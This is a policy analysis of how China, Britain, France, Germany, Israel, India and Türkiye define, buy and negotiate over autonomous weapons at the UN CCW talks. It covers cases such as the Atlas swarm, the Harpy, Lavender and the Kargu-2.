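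The Atlas swarm is more relevant to targeting. In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated the system, which lets one operator direct up to 96 fixed-wing drones. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), the makers claim that the swarm's algorithms let the drones distinguish targets, divide up tasks, adjust their formation and strike.

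Even if the claims are inflated, the ratio of drones to operators suggests that the operator either approves targets in groups or lets the software make some of the choices. If one person had to approve a separate target for each drone and took ten seconds over each, the last drone would wait 16 minutes, which would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm. Paragraph 25 would probably exclude an attack in which the operator marks a particular column of vehicles and the software only assigns drones to them, but not one in which the operator orders the swarm to destroy any air defences in an area. The demonstration doesn't show which of these the PLA would do in combat.

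The GJ-11, a stealth drone meant to accompany piloted aircraft, has reached operational testing. Its autonomy reportedly covers navigation, electronic warfare and strike missions. However, a drone can fly a strike mission by itself and still attack only targets that a planner selected before take-off.

Exports give outsiders the best chance to examine Chinese hardware. Chinese armed drones, including the well-known Wing Loong II and CH-4, have reached dozens of countries and more than a dozen conflict zones. The Lieber Institute describes the exported drones as mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting functions. The exports provide no evidence that China sells weapons that choose their own targets, and they reveal little about what the PLA keeps for its own use.

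The clearest case of a Chinese weapon that chooses its own targets is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that China bought in the 1990s. After launch, it searches for radars and attacks them without further orders. The sale led to a public dispute between the United States and Israel in 2004 and 2005, and China later displayed a similar weapon of its own, the ASN-301. Homing in on radar signals is much simpler than recognizing a vehicle or a person in an image. China's five criteria would not ban the Harpy, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

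China is investing in uncrewed weapons and wants AI to find targets for them. The public evidence that it has fielded a weapon that uses AI to choose its own targets is weaker than the evidence that Russia has, partly because China isn't fighting a war in which an enemy could collect the wreckage of its weapons.

### Hedging and other explanations

Kania saw in the 2018 position an "apparent preference for optionality". On this interpretation China is hedging, or keeping two courses open, and the argument needs four premises:

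1. The Chinese military wants weapons that choose their own targets, or at least the option of having them.
2. The ban that China has proposed would leave it free to build and use them.
3. Supporting a ban earns China goodwill that it would lose by refusing outright.
4. China might accept a stricter ban if its rivals did, and wants to keep that possibility open.

The Chinese military's purchase of the Harpy shows that it would accept a weapon that attacks radars without human approval. The procurement requests and Atlas make a wider interest likely, though they don't prove that it wants to remove human approval for other targets. China's own text shows that the proposed ban is narrow. Supporting a ban could plausibly earn China goodwill, since most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America want new rules. But a government mainly concerned with goodwill would probably have voted for the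 mild 2025 resolution, and China abstained.

China's willingness to accept a stricter ban is the most doubtful premise. It accepted a broad characterization in September 2026 and reportedly expressed some willingness in November. But there is no public sign that it has pressed Russia to negotiate, or delayed or redesigned a weapon to comply with a future treaty. Løvold describes the majority's concessions to Russia and the United States on the conference's last night without mentioning any Chinese effort to win them over. If China would never accept a ban that affected its own weapons, its only option is to build them, and its support for a treaty would commit it to nothing.

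China may also sincerely worry about weapons that escape human control. Kania points out that the Chinese military prizes centralized command and hesitates to give even its human officers much freedom. The Communist Party requires the military to protect its rule, so an unpredictable armed machine could seem a political danger as well as a military one. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Party.

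The same distrust could instead lead Chinese leaders to eventually let software make more decisions, if they trust it more than their subordinates. The CSET researchers report that Chinese leaders doubt the PLA's chain of command, and suggest that the PLA may be tempted to use AI advice in place of inexperienced officers.

Sincere concern about losing control explains why China's criteria for a ban include weapons that nobody can stop and software that evolves unpredictably, but not why a weapon must also be indiscriminate before China would ban it. A government afraid of losing control would want to ban an unstoppable weapon even if it weren't indiscriminate. China does require that humans be able to suspend acceptable weapons, but it leaves enforcement to each country.

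After Mao's death, China joined some arms control treaties that restricted its own forces, according to research by the political scientist Iain Johnston that Kania cites. In 1995, the year governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers, a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight, yet China joined the protocol in 1998. This precedent is some evidence that China's support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is sincere, though the laser was much less valuable to the military than autonomous drones could be.

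Another explanation is that China wants to constrain the United States. Kania describes a Chinese military concept of legal warfare, the use of law to restrict an adversary and make its actions look illegitimate. She suggests China may hope to pressure democracies, whose citizens are more sensitive to the issue. In December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, said that "great powers" in particular should restrain their development of AI weapons, and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. His remarks fit this explanation, and the United States was the obvious target.

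A treaty on China's terms, however, would hardly constrain the United States. A munition that passed the Pentagon's tests would not be indiscriminate or evolve beyond its makers' expectations, so it would escape the ban as easily as a Chinese one. If China mainly wanted to restrict American weapons, we would expect it to have supported a broader text and voted for the 2025 resolution. This explanation fits China's speeches better, since they can embarrass the United States whether or not a treaty follows.

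China's diplomats and its military may also want different things. Kania warned in 2018 of possible "daylight" between them, and the two definitions of an AI weapon are consistent with that. The diplomats might sincerely want a protocol while the PLA pursues swarms with little regard for the Geneva talks. Yet China has kept the same five criteria since 2018, and they suit the military very well. Diplomats working alone would be more likely to have proposed something that restricted the PLA. The government doesn't publish its internal debates, so the two sides could have disagreed and the military could have won.

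These explanations are compatible, but China's response to one proposal would help distinguish them. Suppose other states offered a ban covering only weapons that no human can stop after launch. If China is worried about control, it should accept, because it already says that humans must be able to stop acceptable weapons. If it wants to keep every option, it would object that jamming makes the radio links needed to stop a weapon unreliable.

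### How much China has promised

The proposed ban rules out almost nothing that existing law allows, and no known Chinese weapon meets all five criteria. The requirement that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time is more definite, and would exclude a munition that nobody can call back after launch. That seems to describe the Harpy, which China has bought. The 2022 paper doesn't mention the Harpy or address what countries should do with such weapons they already own. China's calls for restraint in development have no clear meaning, since its government could describe any program as restrained.

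China could reverse its position with few consequences. Its support for a binding instrument depends on conditions that it judges for itself, so it can say indefinitely that they are not yet mature. No court or opposition party could punish the government for breaking a promise made in Geneva. China would lose some standing with governments that want a treaty, but its abstention in 2025 suggests that it can tolerate some loss of this kind.

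Outsiders can check very little. China belongs to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges it to review whether new weapons are lawful, but it discloses hardly anything about these reviews. Procurement requests show what the PLA is asking for, and exported drones show what China is willing to sell, but neither would show whether an officer has to approve the targets of an Atlas swarm.

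Judging by these answers, China's support for the five-part ban commits it to little and reveals little about its intentions. Its conditional support for a treaty looks more like a hedge, though a weak one, because China controls the condition. Other governments can learn more from what China has declined to support. Its objection to general prohibitions and its abstention in 2025 both conflict with its image as a supporter of a treaty, so it had little reason to feign reluctance.

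## The United Kingdom, France and Germany

Britain, France and Germany are allies with similar drone programs. All three once defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that their definitions, like China's criteria, covered almost nothing an army would want. France and Germany said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. Britain took the same position only in November 2026, and left open whether the result should be binding.

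### Britain's definition of 2017

In its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft, the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would grasp what its commander wanted to achieve and choose how to do it, without depending on human oversight. The ministry called a machine that follows programmed rules "automated", however complicated the rules. It added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

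By this standard, a loitering munition that searches an area and dives at whatever its software recognizes as a tank is only automated, because its software takes no account of the commander's reasons for wanting tanks destroyed. Britain could have bought thousands of them and kept its pledge, because the pledge ruled out only a weapon that nobody could build at the time. Today's language models can interpret a commander's written orders fairly well, so the same pledge would rule out more now, but Britain has stopped using the definition.

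A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments. The ministry at first refused to change it. In June 2022 it published a new policy that dropped the test of understanding and rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Weapons that can identify, select and attack targets already exist, so the new pledge restricts more than the old one did. But the ministry says that human involvement can mean either supervising the system in real time or setting its limits in advance. A crew that sets where a munition searches, for how long and for what kind of vehicle arguably meets that standard.

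A second Lords committee asked in 2023 for a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined to adopt one. Britain therefore had a rule about which weapons were acceptable but had not officially defined the weapons that rule covered. The closest it has come to accepting a definition since then was in September 2026, when it joined the consensus on paragraph 25 of the UN text.

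### Britain and the word "negotiate"

In 2015 the Foreign Office said it saw no need for a ban because humanitarian law already regulated such weapons sufficiently. In 2022 Britain co-sponsored the American proposal to clarify existing law. Prime Minister Keir Starmer seemed to want more than that when he told the General Assembly in September 2024 that countries were deploying AI for military use "without agreed rules". But when ministers were asked the following month whether they supported a treaty, one answered only that Britain was working to fulfil the UN group's mandate.

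*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, contrasts that speech with what British diplomats did. In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement in New York that called the CCW the world's best chance of an outcome. Article 36 says the statement's real aim was to keep states from discussing the subject outside Geneva. Four months later, in Geneva, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, called for negotiations, but Britain did not join them.

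The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty (2025) defended Britain's choice of forum in *Autonomous Weapons*, a written answer to a question about treaty negotiations in 2027. He argued that the CCW's conclusions would have the most impact because it is inclusive and expert and works by consensus. This is a reasonable case against a separate treaty that the main military powers would ignore, but it doesn't explain why Britain didn't join the 2025 statement, which asked for negotiations in the CCW under the same consensus rule. In a working paper dated eight days after Doughty's answer, the United Kingdom (2025) praised the rolling text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations" and did not mention negotiations.

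Brazil read out an updated version of the joint statement on 31 August 2026, at the start of the UN group's final session. According to the UN transcript, France and Germany again joined it and Britain did not. In its own speech, Britain supported the phrase "control and human judgment", in that order. It argued that only a person can exercise judgment, while states build control into and around their systems. The phrase went into the final report.

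After the group had adopted the report, the British delegation "warmly" welcomed it and asked for a new mandate that "builds on the results", again without saying what the group should do with them. Britain did not support negotiations until the Review Conference in November, and it left the legal status of their outcome open. This is compatible with two EU diplomats' account to Politico that Britain was privately resisting binding rules, since a government can be willing to negotiate an instrument while working to keep it from being a treaty.

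### France's full and partial autonomy

Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and was beyond all human control. But France has never promised to do without autonomy in weapons. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee built on Parly's position to distinguish two kinds of weapon, and French policy has followed that distinction since.

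France renounces *fully autonomous* weapons, which can change their own rules of operation, including the rules about what to attack, and can act without any human commander's assessment of the situation. It develops *partly autonomous* weapons, which can identify, classify and engage targets by themselves if a commander allows it, but only within limits of time, place and circumstance that the commander has set and the weapons cannot alter.

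The loitering munition that hunts tanks for half an hour in a defined area is partly autonomous in this sense, even though no person chooses which tank it attacks. France has therefore renounced only a weapon that rewrites its own orders. Few commanders would want one, for the same reason few would want the weapon China proposes to ban. France's position rules out somewhat more than China's, because China would ban such a weapon only if it were also indiscriminate and impossible to stop.

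France took the distinction to Geneva in 2022, when it, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other weapons with autonomy. Their proposal was an early form of the two-tier approach.

By 2026 France had accepted that the rules should at least cover the weapons it develops. On 31 August its ambassador told the UN group that the characterization in paragraph 25 should be broad and neutral about technology, because it does not determine what to prohibit. She reads it as covering systems whose components are in different places, and weapons that identify their own targets after a person has made some choices in advance. France is thus prepared to discuss its own munitions as "lethal autonomous weapon systems". This is a real concession compared with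 2021, though France gives up little by making it while states have not agreed on limits for these systems.

In September France was careful about the next step in the talks. On the first day of the preparatory meeting, which has a separate United Nations transcript, it asked for a new mandate "to discuss a future instrument". The next day it said this could be a mandate to negotiate, but that it would work towards anything all parties could accept. Switzerland told the same meeting that it wanted a binding instrument and that more discussion would not be enough.

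### Germany and the ban it once promised

Germany started with the most ambitious words of the three. The 2013 coalition agreement between Christian Democrats and Social Democrats committed the government to work for an international ban on fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. In the 2018 agreement, the parties rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and said they wanted to outlaw them worldwide. In 2021 a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats repeated the promise but added the word "completely", so that it applied to weapons completely outside human control. The 2025 agreement does not appear to repeat the promise, and it lists AI and uncrewed systems among the technologies that the armed forces need.

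The German word in these promises, *Ächtung*, can mean a legal ban or a collective condemnation. German diplomats worked towards condemnation, the weaker of the two. In 2017 Germany and France proposed a political declaration, to be followed by a code of conduct, and presented this as a middle way between a treaty and no action. The following year Germany told the UN group that a weapon had to be able to learn and develop self-awareness to count as autonomous. No machine then had self-awareness, so Germany, too, was offering to ban only weapons that didn't exist.

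The table applies these definitions to the munition that hunts for tanks within limits set by its crew.

| Definition | How it classifies the munition |
|---|---|
| Britain, 2017 | Automated, because it does not understand intent |
| Germany, 2018 | Not autonomous, because it is not self-aware |
| France, 2021 | Partly autonomous, and allowed |
| Britain, 2022 | Acceptable if the crew's limits count as enough human involvement |
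| UN group, 2026 | A lethal autonomous weapon system, but not necessarily a forbidden one |

Germany has since moved to the French position in practice. It signed the joint statements of 2025 and 2026 and preferred a broad characterization to a narrow one in the 2026 session, but it has not campaigned for these positions. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project allied with the treaty campaign, lists the 26 countries that spoke at least five times in the March 2026 session. The list includes Britain and France but not Germany. At the preparatory meeting in September, Germany congratulated the chair and looked forward to "moving on", but its national statement did not ask for a negotiating mandate.

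France and Germany also wrote a paper with Belgium and Singapore on what the Review Conference might decide. Belgium presented it as an impartial list of options. A month later, Belgium and six other states proposed negotiating a binding protocol. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), their plan gave negotiators 25 days in 2027 to produce a draft. Britain, France and Germany did not join the seven. The three allies were closer to one another on a treaty by a fixed date than the joint statements suggest.

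### What the three are buying

Germany has placed the largest known orders for loitering munitions. In February 2026 its parliament's budget committee approved initial contracts worth about €540 million with two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark, mainly to equip the German brigade in Lithuania. The framework contracts could have grown to more than €4 billion, but the committee imposed a lower limit. Press reports in autumn 2025 had put the possible total at up to 12,000 drones, including those from a third supplier. Helsing had announced in 2025 that it would build 6,000 HX-2 munitions for Ukraine.

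German officials say that a person will always decide on the use of lethal force. Helsing says that its HX-2 drone can search for, re-identify and attack targets without a signal, and that a human stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. A human on the loop supervises the weapon and can intervene, but only while there is a signal. The company's description could apply to a drone that only re-identifies a vehicle its operator has marked, or to one that selects the vehicle itself. Paragraph 25 would cover the second kind. The published parts of the contracts don't show which kind the German army has ordered.

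French officials call loitering munitions *munitions téléopérées*, or remotely operated munitions. The name implies a human operator, and an operator who flies the munition by video does choose its target, but the name is weak evidence of what later software will do. The army reportedly ordered about 460 of one small type, the MX-10 Damocles, and began to receive them in 2025. Early in 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces access to models from the French AI company Mistral, but it did not publish the agreement's value.

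Britain has spent more visibly on targeting networks than on munitions. In May 2025 the defence ministry announced more than £1 billion for digital capabilities, chiefly a "digital targeting web" that is meant to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. In the ministry's example, a ship or a satellite detects a threat, and a fighter jet, a drone or a cyber unit disables it. In December the ministry awarded the American company Palantir a contract worth about £240 million, without competition, for software that analyses data and supports decisions in live operations. One of Britain's known purchases of loitering munitions was nearly £30 million of Altius drones for Ukraine.

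On France's reading of paragraph 25, a weapon system's components can be in different places, so a targeting network can fall within the scope of the UN talks even though it has no warhead. A network whose software finds a vehicle, selects it and sends a drone to hit it would be a lethal autonomous weapon system, even if the drone itself can't recognize anything. If an officer picks the vehicle from a list on a screen, the exclusion applies. The classification depends on that one step in the software, and perhaps on whether the officer has five seconds or five minutes for it. Under Britain's 2022 policy, either arrangement might count as human involvement.

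All three also want uncrewed combat aircraft, though most are not yet in service. France plans a stealthy one to accompany its Rafale fighters from the early 2030s, and its maker, Dassault, promises autonomous control with a "man in the loop". The German air force wants such aircraft by about 2029, and several companies are competing to supply them. In January 2026 Britain shortlisted seven companies to design drones that would fly alongside Apache helicopters by 2030, and said that people would still decide when to use weapons. Britain's StormShroud drone, which entered service in 2025 after a £19 million investment, carries a radar jammer but no weapons. These programs give little evidence about who or what will select the targets.

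### Convenient rules or a change of mind

A government might support talks because it now wants limits, or because the proposed limits would no longer restrict anything it plans to buy. The dates help somewhat to distinguish these motives.

Britain's record fits the second explanation. It declined to call for negotiations in 2025, when the text still contained several demanding provisions. In September 2026 delegations deleted or softened many of them, apparently including a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI, and adopted the word order Britain preferred. In November the reference to a binding treaty was removed from the proposed mandate. Britain supported negotiations only after most of these changes. It may also have had other reasons. By then most of its European allies had endorsed the text as a basis for negotiations, and a collapse of the talks would have discredited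 the forum it had defended for years.

The explanation works less well for France and Germany, because they endorsed the text before the deletions. Automated Decision Research points out that all such endorsements refer to versions under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. Germany approved its loitering munitions between the two joint statements and signed the second one anyway. Public documents don't show whether it was confident that the munitions could comply with the stricter draft, was willing to accept some restrictions on them, or expected Russia and the United States to remove the awkward parts.

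France and Germany, however, had less need to change position, because the text had moved towards theirs. Their 2022 proposal already divided weapons into a small forbidden class and a large regulated one, and the weapons they wanted to buy fell in the regulated class. Germany's bigger policy change came earlier, at some point between the ban promised in 2013 and the much narrower one it helped propose in 2022.

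Austria, Switzerland and Panama regretted the deletions that had weakened the report. France called the report a solid foundation but, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, named four subjects that still needed work: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its mission, the technical side of testing, and accountability in practice. The second is the core of France's distinction between full and partial autonomy, so France was asking for a rule it already claims to follow. In their statements at the meeting, neither Britain nor Germany identified anything missing from the report.

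A rule that interferes with a purchase would provide better evidence. Suppose the 2027 drafts again require a human to verify each target AI has identified. That requirement would prevent an HX-2 from choosing a vehicle after losing its signal. If Germany supported the requirement and had that function removed or locked, its policy would have changed. If it supported negotiations but worked to delete the requirement, compatibility would be the better explanation. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Sri Lanka and the Holy See requested in August, would be a weaker test because munitions meant for tanks and artillery could comply with it.

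Internal instructions to British diplomats from 2025 and 2026 would show whether ministers reconsidered the case for limits or merely concluded that the new text was harmless. Contracts would also be useful evidence if they required suppliers to disable autonomous target selection should a treaty forbid it, because a government that expected no treaty, or only a weak one, would have little reason to pay for such a clause.

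### How much the three have committed themselves

Britain's 2017 pledge ruled out only weapons that nobody could build, so Britain gave up nothing by making it. Its 2022 policy rules out weapons that people neither supervise nor limit, which few armed forces would use. France has renounced weapons that can rewrite their own orders, and Germany's most recent pledge rules out weapons completely outside human control. None of these pledges appears to exclude anything that the country has or is buying, though whether Germany's excludes the HX-2 depends on how much human control Germany thinks is enough.

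Their readiness to negotiate is more informative than the pledges. France and Germany agreed to negotiate on a draft that might have restricted their munitions while they continued to buy them. They are hedging openly, since the contracts and the joint statements are both public. The hedge is weak because each can still object to any restriction it dislikes under the consensus rule. Britain's support is less informative because it came after a strict treaty had become less likely.

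Reversing course would be politically easy in all three countries. In Germany, successive coalitions narrowed a written promise and then apparently dropped it, without serious political consequences at home. The German parliament could make a future promise harder to abandon. Its budget committee has to approve every defence contract worth more than €25 million, so it could refuse to pay for munitions that select their own targets, or attach conditions to the money. The British and French parliaments have less control over individual purchases.

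Outsiders can check more in these three countries than in Russia or China. The three governments publish budgets and announce large contracts, and Additional Protocol I requires them to review the legality of new weapons. Committees in both houses of the British Parliament have questioned ministers about AI in weapons, and the Lords committees publicized the weaknesses of the 2017 definition and the lack of a replacement. But the legal reviews are generally secret, and so are the settings that determine whether a munition attacks the vehicle its operator marked or the first one it recognizes.

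## Israel, India and Türkiye

India and Türkiye also acquired the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition that China bought in the 1990s. Israel, India and Türkiye therefore all have experience with a weapon that picks its own targets, and all three resist binding rules on such weapons. Le Poidevin reported in September 2026 that India and Türkiye supported the American preference for guidelines over a treaty. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a binding treaty that November.

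Their votes on Austria's yearly resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee have differed more.

| Year | Israel | India | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2026 | Against | Not against | Not against |

The 2026 entries for India and Türkiye come from a list of the five states that voted no, so they don't show whether the two countries abstained, voted yes or were absent. Israel began voting no in the same year as the United States. India, by contrast, opposed the resolution in 2023, arguing that it would duplicate the work in Geneva. In 2024 it only abstained, even though that year's text went further and set up consultations in New York.

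### Harpy, Harop and the wording Israel wanted

A crew launches Israel's Harpy from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The munition circles for hours, searches for radar signals that match those in its memory and dives at the source, with no operator involved after launch. A later model, the Harop, adds a camera and a radio link, so a person can choose a target from the video and call off the dive. The Harop can also home in on a radar by itself. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016 and on a larger scale in 2020.

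According to the United Nations transcript, Israel told the group of experts on 31 August 2026 that paragraph 25 should cover weapons for which people choose the characteristics of potential targets and the system then identifies, selects and attacks one autonomously. Israel didn't mention the Harpy, but the Harpy works almost exactly this way. Israel would find it hard to argue that the Harpy falls outside the characterization, except perhaps when planners have picked out one particular radar to attack.

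In the same speech, Israel asked for three changes to the paragraph's opening sentence. The table's right-hand column is an inference from Israel's known weapons, not something Israel said.

| Change | Israel's reason | What the change might exclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Designed to" in place of "can" | Weapons law looks at a weapon's intended use | A munition that normally has an operator but can attack alone, such as the Harop |
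| Add "with lethal force" | The talks are about lethal weapons | Air defences that shoot only at rockets, and arguably the Harpy |
| "Integral" components in place of "functionally integrated" ones | Weapons use a lot of outside information that is not part of them | Databases and software that supply targets over a network |

India also preferred "designed to", though it said this was not a red line. It distinguished the phrase from "primarily designed to", wording in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons that has caused disputes. The protocol lets armies treat white phosphorus shells as smoke munitions even though they burn people. Norway argued that a designer's intention is hard to prove and that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, not specifically to kill. The group did not adopt a test based on purpose, so the Harop's ability to attack a radar on its own counts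 even if its crews always use the camera.

Israel had defended the word "lethal" two years earlier on different grounds. It argued that including non-lethal force would pull the talks into subjects outside the convention, such as law enforcement (Varella 2024, *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*). India and China made similar remarks. Austria replied that these systems will have uses in all kinds of contexts, which was a reason to consider human rights law as well. Amnesty International pointed out that weapons often pass from armies to police and border forces. Israel is right that the CCW deals with armed conflict, but the word also matters for air defence, where Israel has some of the most automated systems in the world and a large export business.

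### Why Lavender is not an autonomous weapon

Lavender, the best-known Israeli military AI system, has no warhead. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of it, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. A second system alerted officers when a marked man went home. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten. They said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

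The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing large numbers of civilians in their homes.

The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the military has examined the software, but they described their own work and their accounts agreed on many details. The military's reply confirms that something called Lavender exists, so the dispute is about what it did and how carefully people checked its output. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. This supports part of the officers' account, but not the part about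 the software.

Even if everything the officers said is accurate, Lavender falls outside paragraph 25, because an officer approved each person as a target and an aircrew or another unit then carried out the attack. The paragraph excludes attacks in which people determine the specific target, and it sets no minimum time for that decision. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and each approval would count as a human choice.

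Israel can therefore truthfully deny that Lavender is an autonomous weapon. In its August 2026 speech, it said there was consensus that a weapon is not a LAWS when a human "exercises judgment and selects the target". The denial can be true even if that judgment is poor. The UN draft included measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, but they were written for LAWS and so apparently would not have applied to the officers who used Lavender. Humanitarian law still requires those officers to take precautions and to doubt a weak identification.

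The change Israel wanted, from "functionally integrated" to "integral", would matter if the army ever removed the approving officer. If software then chose a person and sent a drone, the whole network would be an autonomous weapon on France's reading of the text. With the word "integral", Israel could argue that the database was only an outside source of information. Israel's stated worry is still reasonable, since nearly every modern weapon receives data from somewhere, and a definition that included every source would be useless.

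### India's case for waiting

India makes two arguments against an early treaty. One is that the technology is still changing. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, India called the group's agreed elements a strong foundation but asked for a mandate with "sufficient time" to continue deliberating, according to a separate United Nations transcript. It suggested that states use the group to compare how they apply the elements at home. India didn't say what would have to happen before negotiations could start, and because the technology will keep changing, it could make the same argument for years.

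India's other argument is about access to technology. In June 2026 Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva that rules on military AI must not entrench technological divides or stigmatize the technology, NDTV reported. In August India pointed out that paragraph 25 refers to "technological components", most of which have more civilian uses than military ones. It asked for a new paragraph to protect peaceful research, based on one of the 11 guiding principles of 2019. The chair answered that the principles remained valid but the group was now drafting something different.

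After India's first nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries built a system of export controls that restricted its access to nuclear technology for more than three decades. In the early 1990s, Russia cancelled a transfer of rocket engine technology to India's space agency under American pressure. Indian officials remember both as cases in which countries that already had a technology wrote rules that held back those that did not.

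Still, India could have this worry without opposing negotiations. The African states in the CCW told the August session that rules must not constrain the lawful development and acquisition of technology for legitimate defence needs, which is close to India's view, but they still called for a negotiating mandate. The draft dealt with weapons, not with the export of processors or cameras, and India could have negotiated a clause on peaceful uses into a treaty more easily than into a report.

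Singh also said that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", and promoted an Indian framework for trustworthy military AI based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. The framework gives India something concrete to offer other states, but as Singh presented it, it is a way to evaluate AI systems and doesn't identify any weapon that India would give up.

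India's interest in loitering munitions grew after its four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May India said it had attacked air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan and disabled a system at Lahore. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops. A Harop can find radars without an operator's help, so some of these attacks may have been autonomous, but neither government has shown which mode the crews used. India also used the SkyStriker, which an Indian company assembles in Bengaluru with the Israeli firm Elbit. Its operator normally selects the target.

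An Indian drone industry group estimated soon afterwards that the country might spend up to $470 million on uncrewed aircraft within two years, about three times the earlier rate. In December 2025 the defence ministry's procurement council gave initial approval to loitering munitions for the army's artillery regiments, as part of a package worth nearly $9 billion. Initial approval is not a contract, and the announcement didn't mention autonomous targeting. Indian start-ups and state laboratories are also working on swarms and image recognition, but India's clearest autonomous weapons are still the ones it imported from Israel. Public sources give more detail on how many munitions India wants than on which decisions will be left to software.

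### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Türkiye's best-known case is the Kargu-2, a four-rotor drone of about seven kilograms that one soldier can carry. It explodes on or near its target. Its maker, the state-controlled company STM, has advertised autonomous and manual modes and onboard image recognition.

In March 2021 a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya reported on the previous year's fighting, in which Türkiye helped the government in Tripoli push back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers soon reported that a drone might have killed people on its own for the first time.

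The panel had not reported such a killing. It showed that Kargu-2s had reached Libya, published photographs of one and treated the delivery as a violation of the embargo. But it didn't identify any specific attack by a Kargu-2 or anyone injured by one. It also didn't publish mission logs, software or an operator's testimony that would show which mode a crew had used. Its sentence about the hunt covered several kinds of drone and munition. The panel's job was to trace illegal arms deliveries, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether a person or a program had chosen the targets.

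STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. He said the company used autonomy for navigation and for telling objects apart. The need for a button press is hard to reconcile with the panel's description of an attack without a data link, unless the operator presses the button before the link is lost. His account also sounds more modest than STM's advertising. STM had reason to impress buyers before the panel's report and to reassure critics after it, so neither the advertising nor the interview settles what the software could do.

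The evidence of autonomous attacks is weaker for the Kargu-2 than for Russia's V2U, because the later V2Us had no radio, while the Kargu-2 has a link that its crew can use. A Kargu-2 may well have attacked someone autonomously in Libya, but nobody has shown it. The combat record wouldn't decide the classification under paragraph 25, which depends on what the drone can do.

### What Türkiye wants kept out of the text

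Türkiye raised one of the most detailed lists of objections at the August 2026 session. It called the elements a "technical, non-binding reference" and complained that "should" kept turning into "must". It asked for an explicit statement that the text creates no new obligations. The chair replied that, as he had said several times, the group was not writing a binding instrument. In a later statement on the final wording, also in a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one.

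Two of Türkiye's objections relate directly to weapons like the Kargu-2. Türkiye wanted to restore a sentence saying that human control does not imply constant direct control. It also worried that a deletion might extend one requirement beyond the time when a system is operating. It said this could cause trouble for systems that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. Most armies with drones share this problem, but Türkiye's wording would also protect a munition that looks for its own target after losing its link.

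Türkiye is willing to accept non-binding rules, such as the American declaration of 2023 on military AI. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the signatories. Türkiye has therefore been fairly consistent in accepting statements of good practice and rejecting anything that could become a legal duty.

### Exports and rivals

Israel's defence exports reached about $14.8 billion in 2024, a record at the time, and its arms companies export most of what they make. Türkiye exported about $7.1 billion in defence and aerospace products that year, including roughly $1.8 billion from Baykar, whose TB2 drone became famous after wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. In the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, India fired Israeli munitions and said, based on wreckage, that Pakistan had used Turkish drones.

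A treaty could hurt this trade if buyers joined it and then had to limit how long a munition searches or which targets it attacks. The loss would probably be smaller than the export totals suggest, because nearly half of Israel's 2024 exports were missiles, rockets and air-defence systems, and a person pilots the TB2 and chooses its targets. A Harop crew could use the munition's camera to comply with a rule requiring a person to select the target. Export income gives both governments a reason to dislike uncertainty about future rules, but it probably does not fully explain their opposition.

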